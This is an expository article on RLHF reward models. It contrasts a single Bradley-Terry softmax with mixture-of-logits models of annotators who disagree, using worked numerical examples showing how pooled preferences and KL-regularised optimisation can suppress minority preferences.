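# One softmax or a mixture of logits: modelling annotators who disagree

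## How scores become choice probabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers show annotators two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and fit a second model, the reward model, to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores.

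Some annotators prefer short replies while others want every caveat, and splits on moral or political questions may reflect lasting differences in values. The usual reward model uses one set of scores for everybody and treats disagreement as random variation around them. An alternative from econometrics models the population as several groups, or a spread of tastes, each with its own scores. The two kinds of model can fit the same data equally well while describing different populations, and the difference matters most to people in the minority.

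### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments on several language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a current source, and the annotator prefers that answer. Standard notation represents the comparison as a triple of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. The triple doesn't identify the annotator, so the triples alone don't show whether two comparisons came from the same person.

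In that example one answer was wrong, but correctness doesn't settle many comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree and that some annotators reward length or confidence for its own sake.

A reward model assigns each response a score $r(x,y)$. Developers often build one from a pretrained language model by removing the output layer and adding a layer that produces a single number. The number means nothing until a rule connects it to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. For two responses A and B,

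$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring option a 70% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding five to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the scores.

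With more than two responses on offer, the same rule becomes the softmax. The chance that someone picks $y$ from a set $S$ is

$$P(y\mid x,S)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'\in S}e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to full rankings by applying the softmax repeatedly, as if the annotator chose the top response, removed it, and then chose the next from those that remained. If $e^{r}$ is 5 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, then A comes first with probability 5/10 and B then beats C with probability 3/5, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.3. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) applies this model to data in which a labeler ranks K responses at once. At K = 2, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. All of these are single-softmax models, which use one set of scores for the whole population and one softmax to turn those scores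 into choice probabilities.

Developers fit the scores by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this is the ordinary binary cross-entropy loss, with the preferred response as the positive class. Suppose 100 annotators each judge the same pair once, and 70 choose A. If A scores $d$ higher than B, the average loss is $-0.7\log\sigma(d)-0.3\log\sigma(-d)$. Its slope is $\sigma(d)-0.7$, so the minimum is where $\sigma(d)=0.7$, at $d=\ln(7/3)\approx 0.85$. The fitted gap reproduces the observed 70% share, whatever reasons the other 30 annotators had for choosing B.

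The scores then steer the language model. In this setting the model goes by the name of policy, written $\pi(y\mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Simply maximising the score is risky, because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's flaws. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this step:

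$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy by solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^{*}$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Developers approximate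 the solution with reinforcement-learning algorithms, several of which are described in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). Direct preference optimisation instead rewrites the score gap in terms of the policy, puts that into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. This removes the need for a separate reward model but still assumes one softmax for all annotators.

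For the pair that split annotators 70/30, suppose the reference policy produces only A and B, each half the time. With $\beta=1$, the trained policy produces A 70% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula multiplies the score gap by ten, which raises the odds of A to $(7/3)^{10}$, so B appears about once in 4,800 responses. The reward model's scores match the annotators' split, but the policy step nearly eliminates it. That is a good result if the votes for B were mistakes, but a much worse one if those annotators preferred B.

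### Where the softmax comes from

Random utility theory derives the softmax from a model of choice. Each response's total is its score plus a random term, and the response with the highest total is chosen. The random terms are assumed to be independent and to follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Under these assumptions, the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax of the scores.

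For response $i$ to win with a total of $t$, its own total must land at $t$ and all the others must fall below. Multiplying the density for $i$ by the probabilities for the rest, and adding up over all values of $t$, gives

$$P(i)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{r_i-t}\,\exp\Big(-e^{-t}\sum_j e^{r_j}\Big)\,dt=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

Substituting $u=e^{-t}$ turns the integral into a plain exponential one. The choice of Gumbel noise is largely for convenience. Normally distributed noise instead gives the psychologist Louis Thurstone's model, in which the cumulative normal curve replaces $\sigma$.

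The derivation also shows that the scores are measured relative to the spread of the noise. Doubling the spread of the random terms halves every fitted gap, so a small gap may reflect a mild preference or careless judging. Some models separate the two by giving each annotator $u$ a reliability factor $\gamma_u$, so that the choice probability becomes $\sigma(\gamma_u(s_i-s_j))$, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the common scores; *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares variants of this kind with plain Bradley-Terry. These models require a record of who judged what. As long as the factors are positive, they also assume that all annotators order the responses the same way and differ only in how noisily they judge.

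### Two readings of a 70/30 split

The mathematics does not determine what the random term represents. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, gives two interpretations.

Psychologists going back to Thurstone in 1927 and R. Duncan Luce in 1959 have treated each person's choices as probabilistic. The same annotator, shown the same pair on another day, may choose differently. On this view, a 70/30 split describes a typical annotator who would choose one option 70% of the time and the other 30%.

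Economists, including McFadden and Charles Manski, instead attribute the randomness to what the analyst does not know. In McFadden's model, each individual's choice is deterministic. The analyst draws people at random and records each person's choice, the options available and some attributes, such as age and income. A person's utility for an option is the sum of a part shared by everyone with the same attributes and a part specific to that person, both of them fixed. The choice probability is the chance that a randomly drawn person has a utility function that ranks the option highest. On this reading, a 70/30 split describes a population in which each person's preference is fixed and 70% prefer A.

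McFadden, writing in ACCESS Magazine, credited Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Luce with the psychology behind the method, and described the probabilities as the product of a distribution of tastes. The formula took on this subject when it moved from psychology to economics, so that economists could account for differences between people. McFadden (2000) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices*, that before the 1960s economists who applied theory to data usually worked with a representative agent and treated the market as that agent's behaviour on a larger scale.

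Real annotators presumably do both. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), on experiments with lotteries, lists differences between people and inconsistency within a person as two separate sources of random choice. The trouble is that the split alone cannot separate them. Consider three populations:

| Population | Share choosing A when asked once | Share giving the same answer when asked twice |
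|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.7 | 70% | 58% |
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 70% | 100% |
| Half choose A with probability 0.9, half with probability 0.5 | 70% | 66% |

(The last column assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given that person's probabilities.)

Suppose each annotator is drawn at random from a large population and answers once about this one pair. Any particular sequence of answers with $k$ votes for A among $n$ annotators then has probability $0.7^{k}\times 0.3^{\,n-k}$, whichever population produced it. Because the likelihoods are identical, no statistical method can tell the populations apart. A million more annotators would make the estimate of 70% more precise but would not reveal its cause. A single softmax with a gap of 0.85 fits all three populations perfectly. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (2012)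 makes the more general point that the two readings predict the same aggregate behaviour when people choose independently, but different aggregate behaviour when people influence one another.

The populations differ in the last column of the table, and filling it in requires at least two answers from the same person. Anonymous data don't record which annotator made each comparison. Annotator-linked data, which econometricians call panel data, link several judgments to the same annotator. Even then, asking the identical question twice is a poor test, because an annotator who repeats an answer may have a settled taste or may just remember the first answer. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) cautions that repeated answers by one subject may be correlated to varying degrees. It is more informative to ask different questions that depend on the same taste, and check whether a person who chose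 the terse answer about cooking also chooses the terse answer about tax.

### The mixture of logits

The Bradley-Terry formula follows if all annotators are identical, but McFadden also derived it from people who differ. Descriptions of the model often claim that it treats all annotators as identical, which is a little too strong. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* makes this claim, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the absence of annotator effects among the model's assumptions. A single softmax does exclude disagreement that follows a pattern across responses. Its random terms are independent across responses, so knowing that someone likes one terse answer unusually well doesn't help predict how they will judge the next one. Tastes are rarely independent in this way, since someone who dislikes hedging will dislike it in a great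 many responses.

A mixture of logits lets the pattern in. It divides the population into types, groups of annotators who share one set of scores, and averages their softmaxes:

$$P(y\mid x,S)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\frac{e^{r_k(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'\in S}e^{r_k(x,y')}},$$

where $r_k$ is the score function of type $k$ and the weights $w_k$ are the types' shares of the population, which sum to one. For a pair, each term is just $w_k\,\sigma(r_k(A)-r_k(B))$. *MiCRo* (2025), a method for personalised reward models, uses this form for annotators and lets the weights depend on the prompt.

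With a finite number of unobserved types the model is a latent-class logit. The continuous form, mixed logit, replaces the list of types with a spread of tastes. A vector of features $z(y)$ describes each response (its length, say, or its bluntness), a person's taste vector $\theta$ says how much each feature counts for that person, and the sum becomes an integral over the density $f$ of tastes:

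$$P(y\mid S)=\int\frac{e^{\theta\cdot z(y)}}{\sum_{y'\in S}e^{\theta\cdot z(y')}}\,f(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

*Logic-Logit* (Zhang, Ren and Li, 2026) describes each person as following an ordinary softmax, but with a taste vector that the analyst cannot see and treats as a random draw. The weights $w_k$ and the density $f$ are both forms of the mixing distribution, the distribution of types or tastes over the population.

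A mixture of logits can attribute a split among annotators to individuals wavering, to differences between types of annotator, or to both. Individuals can waver because each type has its own softmax. As the score gaps within every type widen, the model approaches a population of perfectly consistent annotators. With only one type ($K=1$), the model is a single softmax.

The mixture applies the softmax to each type's scores and then averages the resulting probabilities. For example, if one type scores A above B by 4 and an equally common type scores B above A by 1, they choose A 98% and 27% of the time, which averages to 63%. Averaging the scores first would give a gap of 1.5 in favour of A, and a single softmax would then predict 82%, which is too high.

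According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, McFadden and Kenneth Train showed that a mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as desired. This flexibility also makes mixtures of logits hard to determine from data, and Fang and colleagues call them notoriously difficult to analyse. Econometricians have long studied how to estimate them.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

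Under a single softmax, the odds between two responses do not depend on which other responses are available. Dividing the softmax probability of A by that of B cancels the denominators and leaves $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Luce made a version of it the axiom of his theory. A mixture generally lacks this property, so the two models make different predictions. The property is very useful for reward modelling because it lets a developer learn scores from pairs and then apply them to a huge set of responses that no annotator saw together.

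Gerard Debreu, reviewing Luce's book in 1960, pointed out the weakness that textbooks now teach as the red bus–blue bus problem. Suppose people split evenly between a terse answer and a detailed one, and we then add a second detailed answer, barely different from the first and with the same score. A single softmax gives each of the three a third, so the share choosing a detailed answer rises from a half to two thirds. But if half the population firmly wants terseness and half firmly wants detail, the terse answer keeps its half and the two detailed answers split the other half. The odds of the terse answer against the original detailed one then go from 1:1 to 2:1, so the population violates the axiom even though each type, taken by itself, obeys it.

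In pairwise data, where every menu has two items, the property means that the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Patterned disagreement among annotators can produce data that are far from satisfying this rule. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, and two thirds prefer B to C, so the rule implies odds of 4:1 for A over C. But two thirds actually prefer C to A. No set of scores reproduces these majorities, even though every annotator is consistent. An analyst who assumes a representative agent would wrongly conclude that the agent is irrational. *Is Complexity the Problem?* identifies this mistake as a hazard of pooling choices from people with different preferences.

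Breaches like this can appear only with at least three responses. For $n$ responses, Fang and colleagues count $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities but only $n-1$ free numbers in a single softmax to match them. Two responses give one number for one probability, so the fit is always perfect, but ten give nine numbers for 45 probabilities. Even anonymous data can therefore be inconsistent with a single softmax, if the comparisons overlap enough. Such an inconsistency does not prove that people differ, because one person whose judgments shift with the pair shown could produce the same cycle.

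## A worked example with a majority and a minority

A single softmax can match any split between two responses and still rank them in the opposite order from the annotators' average score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show this in *The Sign Estimator* with two types of annotator. In a slightly adapted version of their example, response 0 is a plain answer and response 1 is the same answer with a joke in it. Seventy percent of the annotators mildly like the joke and score response 1 one point above response 0. The other 30% find the joke offensive and score response 1 four points below response 0. Each type follows its own softmax, and the noise has the same spread for everyone.

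The majority type therefore chooses response 1 with probability $\sigma(1)=0.73106$, and the minority type with probability $\sigma(-4)=0.01799$. Across the population,

$$P(1\text{ over }0)=0.7\times 0.73106+0.3\times 0.01799=0.51714.$$

A developer who pools the judgments and fits one softmax gets a gap of $\ln(0.51714/0.48286)=+0.069$, which slightly favours response 1. Average utility, the mean of each person's score over the population, favours response 2, with a gap of $0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-4)=-0.5$.

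The two measures disagree because a comparison records only which response won, not by how much. The minority type already rejects response 1 98% of the time, so a stronger preference would hardly change its votes. If it scored response 1 a hundred points below response 0 instead of four, response 1 would still win 51.2% of comparisons, while average utility would fall to −29.3. With the minority's gap at four points, the pooled fit favours response 1 whenever the majority type exceeds 67.6% of the population, but average utility favours it only above 80%, so the measures disagree at any share between those values, including the 70% used here.

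Calling the pooled fit wrong assumes that average utility is the right goal and that a point means the same for everyone. The second assumption fails if the minority judges more carefully, with noise half as wide as the majority's. Its fitted gap of four would then be worth only two of the majority's points, and average utility would be $0.7-0.6=+0.1$, in favour of the joke, even though every choice probability would stay the same. Aouad and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming equal noise, as does the rest of this example.

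### Where the predictions differ

One softmax with a gap of 0.069 and the mixture with its two types give the same probability for a single vote by these annotators on this pair, but many of their other predictions differ. The figures assume that noise is drawn independently for each judgment.

| Prediction | One softmax | Mixture | Data needed to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 beats response 0 | 51.7% | 51.7% | Anonymous |
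| Two different annotators agree on the pair | 50.1% | 50.1% | Anonymous |
| One annotator, asked twice, gives the same answer | 50.1% | 71.4% | Annotator-linked |
| An annotator who chose the plain answer chooses the joke in a similar pair | 51.7% | 29.6% | Annotator-linked |
| Response 1 wins against response 0 and an exact copy of response 0 | 34.9% | 40.6% | Anonymous, with three responses on offer |

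Two annotators agree if both choose response 1 or both choose response 0. Two people drawn at random agree with probability $0.51714^2+0.48286^2=0.501$ under either model, because their types are independent. Under a single softmax, one person asked twice gives the same answer with this same probability, because everybody has the same choice probability.

Under the mixture, the second answer comes from the same type as the first. A member of the majority type repeats an answer with probability $0.73106^2+0.26894^2=0.607$, and a member of the minority type with probability $0.01799^2+0.98201^2=0.965$. The weighted average is

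$$0.7\times 0.607+0.3\times 0.965=0.714.$$

Annotators thus agree with themselves 21 percentage points more often than with one another. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove more generally that the gap between the two rates measures lasting differences between people. Their proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's type, which fails if the annotator remembers the first answer.

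Even without memory of earlier answers, an annotator would give the same answer every time on McFadden's reading, because each person's tastes are fixed. This would hold even in a population with only one set of scores. High self-agreement on one pair is therefore evidence against fresh noise around common scores, but it does not establish that there are types. This is another reason to ask about a different pair.

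### Predicting the next answer

Suppose an annotator chooses the plain answer, and the next question again offers a plain answer and one with a joke. Both types of annotator have the same score gaps as before. Under the single softmax, the first choice doesn't change the chance of choosing the joke, which remains 51.7%.

Under the mixture, the first choice is evidence about the annotator's type. Bayes' rule gives

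$$P(\text{minority type}\mid\text{chose }0)=\frac{0.3\times 0.98201}{0.48286}=0.610.$$

One answer has raised the probability that this person belongs to the minority type from 30% to 61%. The chance that they choose the joke next time is therefore

$$0.390\times 0.73106+0.610\times 0.01799=0.296.$$

An annotator who chose the joke on the first question has a 99% chance of belonging to the majority type and a 72.4% chance of choosing the joke again. Three plain answers in a row on questions like this are enough to raise the probability of the minority type to 95%.

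Personalised reward models depend on this kind of inference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of their choices. If everyone shared one set of scores, there would be nothing personal to infer. Even under a mixture, a person's earlier answers help predict later ones only on questions where the types differ. For example, knowing that someone dislikes jokes may not help predict which of two proofs they prefer.

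A developer can test these predictions without knowing who the annotators are, as long as an arbitrary code links each person's judgments. Even two linked judgments per person are informative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to estimate how widely score gaps vary between people.

### Adding a duplicate

Anonymous data can still separate the models if annotators choose from more than two responses. Add an exact copy of response 0, so that the menu has one joke and two identical plain answers. With a gap of 0.069, the value of $e^{r}$ is 1.071 for response 1 and 1 for each plain answer. The single softmax gives response 1 a share of

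$$\frac{1.071}{1.071+1+1}=0.349.$$

Under the mixture, the share is

$$0.7\times\frac{e}{e+2}+0.3\times\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+2}=0.7\times 0.5761+0.3\times 0.0091=0.406.$$

Each type obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding the copy does not change its odds of response 1 against the original response 0. These odds are $e$ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, for the majority type and $e^{-4}$ to 1, or about 1 to 55, for the minority type. In the population as a whole, however, adding the copy raises the odds from 1.07 to 1.37.

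The copy takes 50% of the minority type's choices but only 21% of the majority type's. The minority type loses more because it nearly always wants a plain answer and now has two to choose from. Among the annotators who still choose one of the two original responses, the majority type's share therefore rises from 70% to 78%. The population odds depend on this mix, so they move towards the joke even though no annotator's own odds have changed.

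The choice of menu can therefore decide which response a single softmax ranks first, even when the annotators' opinions stay the same. When fitted to menus with a second plain answer, the softmax gives response 1 a lead of $\ln 1.37=0.31$. If the menu instead contains two copies of the joke and one plain answer, the plain answer gets 39.8% of choices and each joke gets 30.1%. The fitted gap is then $\ln(0.301/0.398)=-0.28$, which puts the plain answer first.

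Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, produced a reversal of this sort with text from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. When annotators compared one response from each model and a large majority preferred GPT-4's, the reward model scored GPT-4's responses higher. When each menu contained one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4, the reward model scored GPT-3.5's responses higher, despite the same kind of majority. This can happen because the majority splits its choices among similar responses. If 70% of annotators want an informative answer and divide evenly among three, each gets 23.3%. The other 30% all choose the one concise answer, so a single softmax scores it higher by $\ln(0.300/0.233)=0.25$.

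The mixture reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If annotators recognised the copy as the same answer and ignored it, response 1 would keep its original 51.7%, but the mixture predicts 40.6%. Each type's softmax gives the copy independent noise, and so another chance to be chosen. For this reason alone, the majority type's share for the joke falls from 73% to 58%.

Exact copies are also rare in practice. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a developer could merge the data for exact copies, and treats near-copies as the realistic case. Two answers that make the same points in different words might compete for the same annotators much as exact copies do, but someone has to judge how similar the answers are.

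Like cycles in pairwise data, a failed single-softmax prediction would not prove that people differ, because one person's choices can also shift with the menu. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) lists several ways an added option changes people's choices. The new option may take votes mainly from similar options, make an option that clearly beats it look better, or turn another option into an attractive compromise. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) describes Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects, in which a chooser picks a feature and discards every option without it. This process also explains why similar options compete.

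### What optimisation does to a minority

A small $\beta$ nearly eliminates the less popular answer when votes split 70/30, and a 10% minority fares far worse. Suppose that 90% of annotators always choose response A and the other 10% always choose response B. The pooled gap is $\ln(0.9/0.1)=\ln 9\approx 2.20$. With these two responses and a reference policy that produces each half the time, the KL-regularised optimum gives

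$$\frac{\pi^{*}(A)}{\pi^{*}(B)}=e^{(\ln 9)/\beta}=9^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=1$ the policy reproduces the 90/10 split. At $\beta=0.5$ the odds against B are 81 to 1, so B appears in 1.2% of responses. At $\beta=0.1$ the odds are $9^{10}$ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, so B practically never appears.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. They stress that it can occur even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so better reward modelling alone would not prevent it. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes the same mechanism in image generators, where the policy concentrates on the single output with the highest reward as $\beta$ approaches zero.

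Why annotators disagree affects who gets the answers they would have chosen. Suppose a hundred questions each get a 90/10 vote, and a policy always gives the more popular answer. If every annotator picks the popular answer with 90% probability, each gets the answer they would have chosen on about 90 questions. If the same 10% dissent every time, the other 90% get their choice on all hundred questions and the dissenters get theirs on none. The scores and the policy are the same in both cases.

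Setting $\beta=1$ preserves the split only if the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, because the formula multiplies the reward odds by the reference odds. If the reference produces A 1% of the time, the trained policy's odds for A are $9\times(1/99)$, or 1 to 11, so it usually gives the minority's answer. If the reference produces A 99% of the time, the odds for A are 891 to 1. Lopsided references seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference policy usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect this is partly due to length, since a response's probability is a product over its tokens and shrinks as the text grows.

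Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. The optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{r}$, so it reproduces the reward model's split regardless of the reference policy. However, the method sometimes produced nonsense when applied to every possible string of text, including one answer that repeated the word "thank" over and over. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the entropy bonus only for responses to which the reference policy assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest. The revised method reduced a measure of the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 under standard training to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

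Matching the vote is still a limited goal, because votes do not directly show how large a group is or how strongly it feels. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which 90% of people prefer one response by half a point of utility, while 10% find it offensive and score it 10.5 points below the alternative. The offensive response wins only 56% of comparisons because the majority's preference is weak. A policy that matched the vote would therefore produce it more than half the time, even though its average utility is 0.6 below that of the alternative.

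Optimising average utility instead can produce a policy that rarely gives the majority the answer it prefers. In the 70/30 example with an even-handed reference and $\beta=0.1$, the pooled gap of 0.069 gives a policy that includes the joke 67% of the time. A developer who knew both types' scores and used the average of −0.5 would get odds of $e^{5}$, or 148 to 1, in favour of the plain answer. The joke would then appear in 0.7% of responses, although 70% of annotators mildly prefer it. Other ways to combine the types' scores, such as max-min and regret objectives, weigh the two groups differently.

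## What a single fitted score recovers when people differ

When annotators want different things and compare three or more responses, usually no single set of scores matches every vote share. Training still produces scores, and several proofs establish what those scores mean. Most of the proofs assume unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response, so hiring more annotators would not remove the errors they describe.

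### The closest single softmax

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers response $a$ to response $b$, while the scores predict a share $q=\sigma(r_a-r_b)$. The average loss on this pair is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy of the vote, $H(p)$, doesn't depend on the scores. The KL divergence between the observed and predicted votes does, and it is zero only when $q=p$. Adding up the pairs, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that training minimises

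$$\sum_{\{a,b\}}w_{ab}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ab}\,\|\,\sigma(r_a-r_b)\big),$$

where $w_{ab}$ is the fraction of comparisons that pit $a$ against $b$. In geometric language, training projects the observed vote shares onto the Bradley-Terry family. If some set of scores reproduces all the shares, training finds it. If none does, the answer depends on the weights, and so on which pairs the developer chose to show.

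In the earlier example of a majority cycle, two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If annotators see all three pairs equally often, the closest single softmax gives every response the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If they see A against B eight times as often as either other pair, the softmax predicts that A beats B 64% of the time, close to the true 67%. But to fit that pair it has to score A above C and C above B, so it predicts that B beats C, and that C beats A, 43% of the time, when the true figure for both is 67%.

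The way a dataset is built can make a single softmax fit it exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this happens whenever, for a given prompt, the winning responses are drawn independently from one distribution and the losing responses from another. The score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the winning density to the losing density. A developer who builds synthetic comparisons by pairing a good model's outputs with a bad model's meets this condition by design, so a good fit to such data is no evidence that people agree.

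### The Borda order

The projection describes the vote shares that the fitted scores approximate, but a policy depends mostly on which response scores highest. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count when annotators see all pairs equally often. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the others.

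The proof needs only the first-order condition. With $n$ responses and equal weights, the slope of the loss with respect to $r_a$ is proportional to $\sum_{c\neq a}[\sigma(r_a-r_c)-p_{ac}]$. At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_{c\neq a}p_{ac}=\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_c).$$

Each response's predicted wins therefore add up to its actual wins, even if the prediction for every single pair is wrong. Now add one half to both sides, which is the value of $\sigma(r_a-r_a)$. The right-hand side becomes

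$$F(r_a)=\sum_{c}\sigma(r_a-r_c),$$

with the sum running over all $n$ responses. $F$ is the same function for every response, and it is strictly increasing. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher score, and the reverse.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity to Zermelo and count several independent rediscoveries, all made under the assumption that the data came from a Bradley-Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues dropped that assumption to study "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and, in a dataset that mixes the two criteria, whether the annotator judged helpfulness or harmlessness.

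In one example, a company's chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little convenience, while poorer students lose advice they need to work out whether they can afford college. Mentioning the grant would have the higher average utility but not the higher Borda count.

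It would be natural to conclude that the fitted score just follows the majority. With two responses it does. With three it can go against both the majority and average utility, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with a population whose members always choose the response they value more:

| Response | Utilities | Average utility | Wins against the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.57 |
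| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 0.33 |

(The same 60% who value A give B a 3, and the Borda counts include a tie of each response with itself.)

A beats both B and C and has more than twice B's average utility, but the fitted model ranks B first because B beats C by so much. Solving the first-order conditions for these votes puts B's score about 0.15 above A's. The model therefore predicts that A beats B 46% of the time, while in the data A wins 60% of those comparisons.

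Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility rank responses in the same order if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, except for some unusual distributions. This condition fits random variation better than lasting differences in taste.

### Which pairs people compare

The equal-weights assumption can affect the fitted order. Halpern and colleagues give the general version of the theorem, in which a developer draws both members of each pair independently from some distribution over responses. The fitted order is then the order of Borda counts against opponents drawn from that distribution. Changing the distribution can therefore change the order, even if people's preferences stay the same.

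Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator. One type scores three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average score, 5, against 4.5 for the first. These two are almost tied when compared directly, because each type strongly prefers a different one. Comparisons with the third response can change which of them ranks higher, because the first response beats it 57% of the time and the second only 52%. If the third response makes up 2% of the draws and the other two are equally common, the fitted order ranks the second response highest. At 4%, it ranks the first response highest.

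To see whether this happens outside constructed cases, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated a score for each answer option within each political group and computed the Borda order under different sampling distributions. Some change in sampling altered the order for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability away from uniform was enough to alter the order. The options were survey answers, not chatbot responses, and the result depends on a model that turns survey answers into scores, but it suggests that the problem is fairly common.

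Public leaderboards have the same problem. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, ranks the models by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its ranking may partly reflect how it chooses which models to compare.

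### How much a strong preference counts

The Borda theorem describes how a fit combines people's votes. Proposition 1 of Aouad and colleagues describes how it combines their tastes. As in mixed logit, a person with taste vector $\theta$ has a score gap of $\theta\cdot x$ for a pair, where $x$ is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The developer fits one taste vector $\hat\theta$ to everybody's choices. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

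$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\hat\theta\cdot x)\,x\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\sigma(\theta\cdot x)\big]\,x\Big].$$

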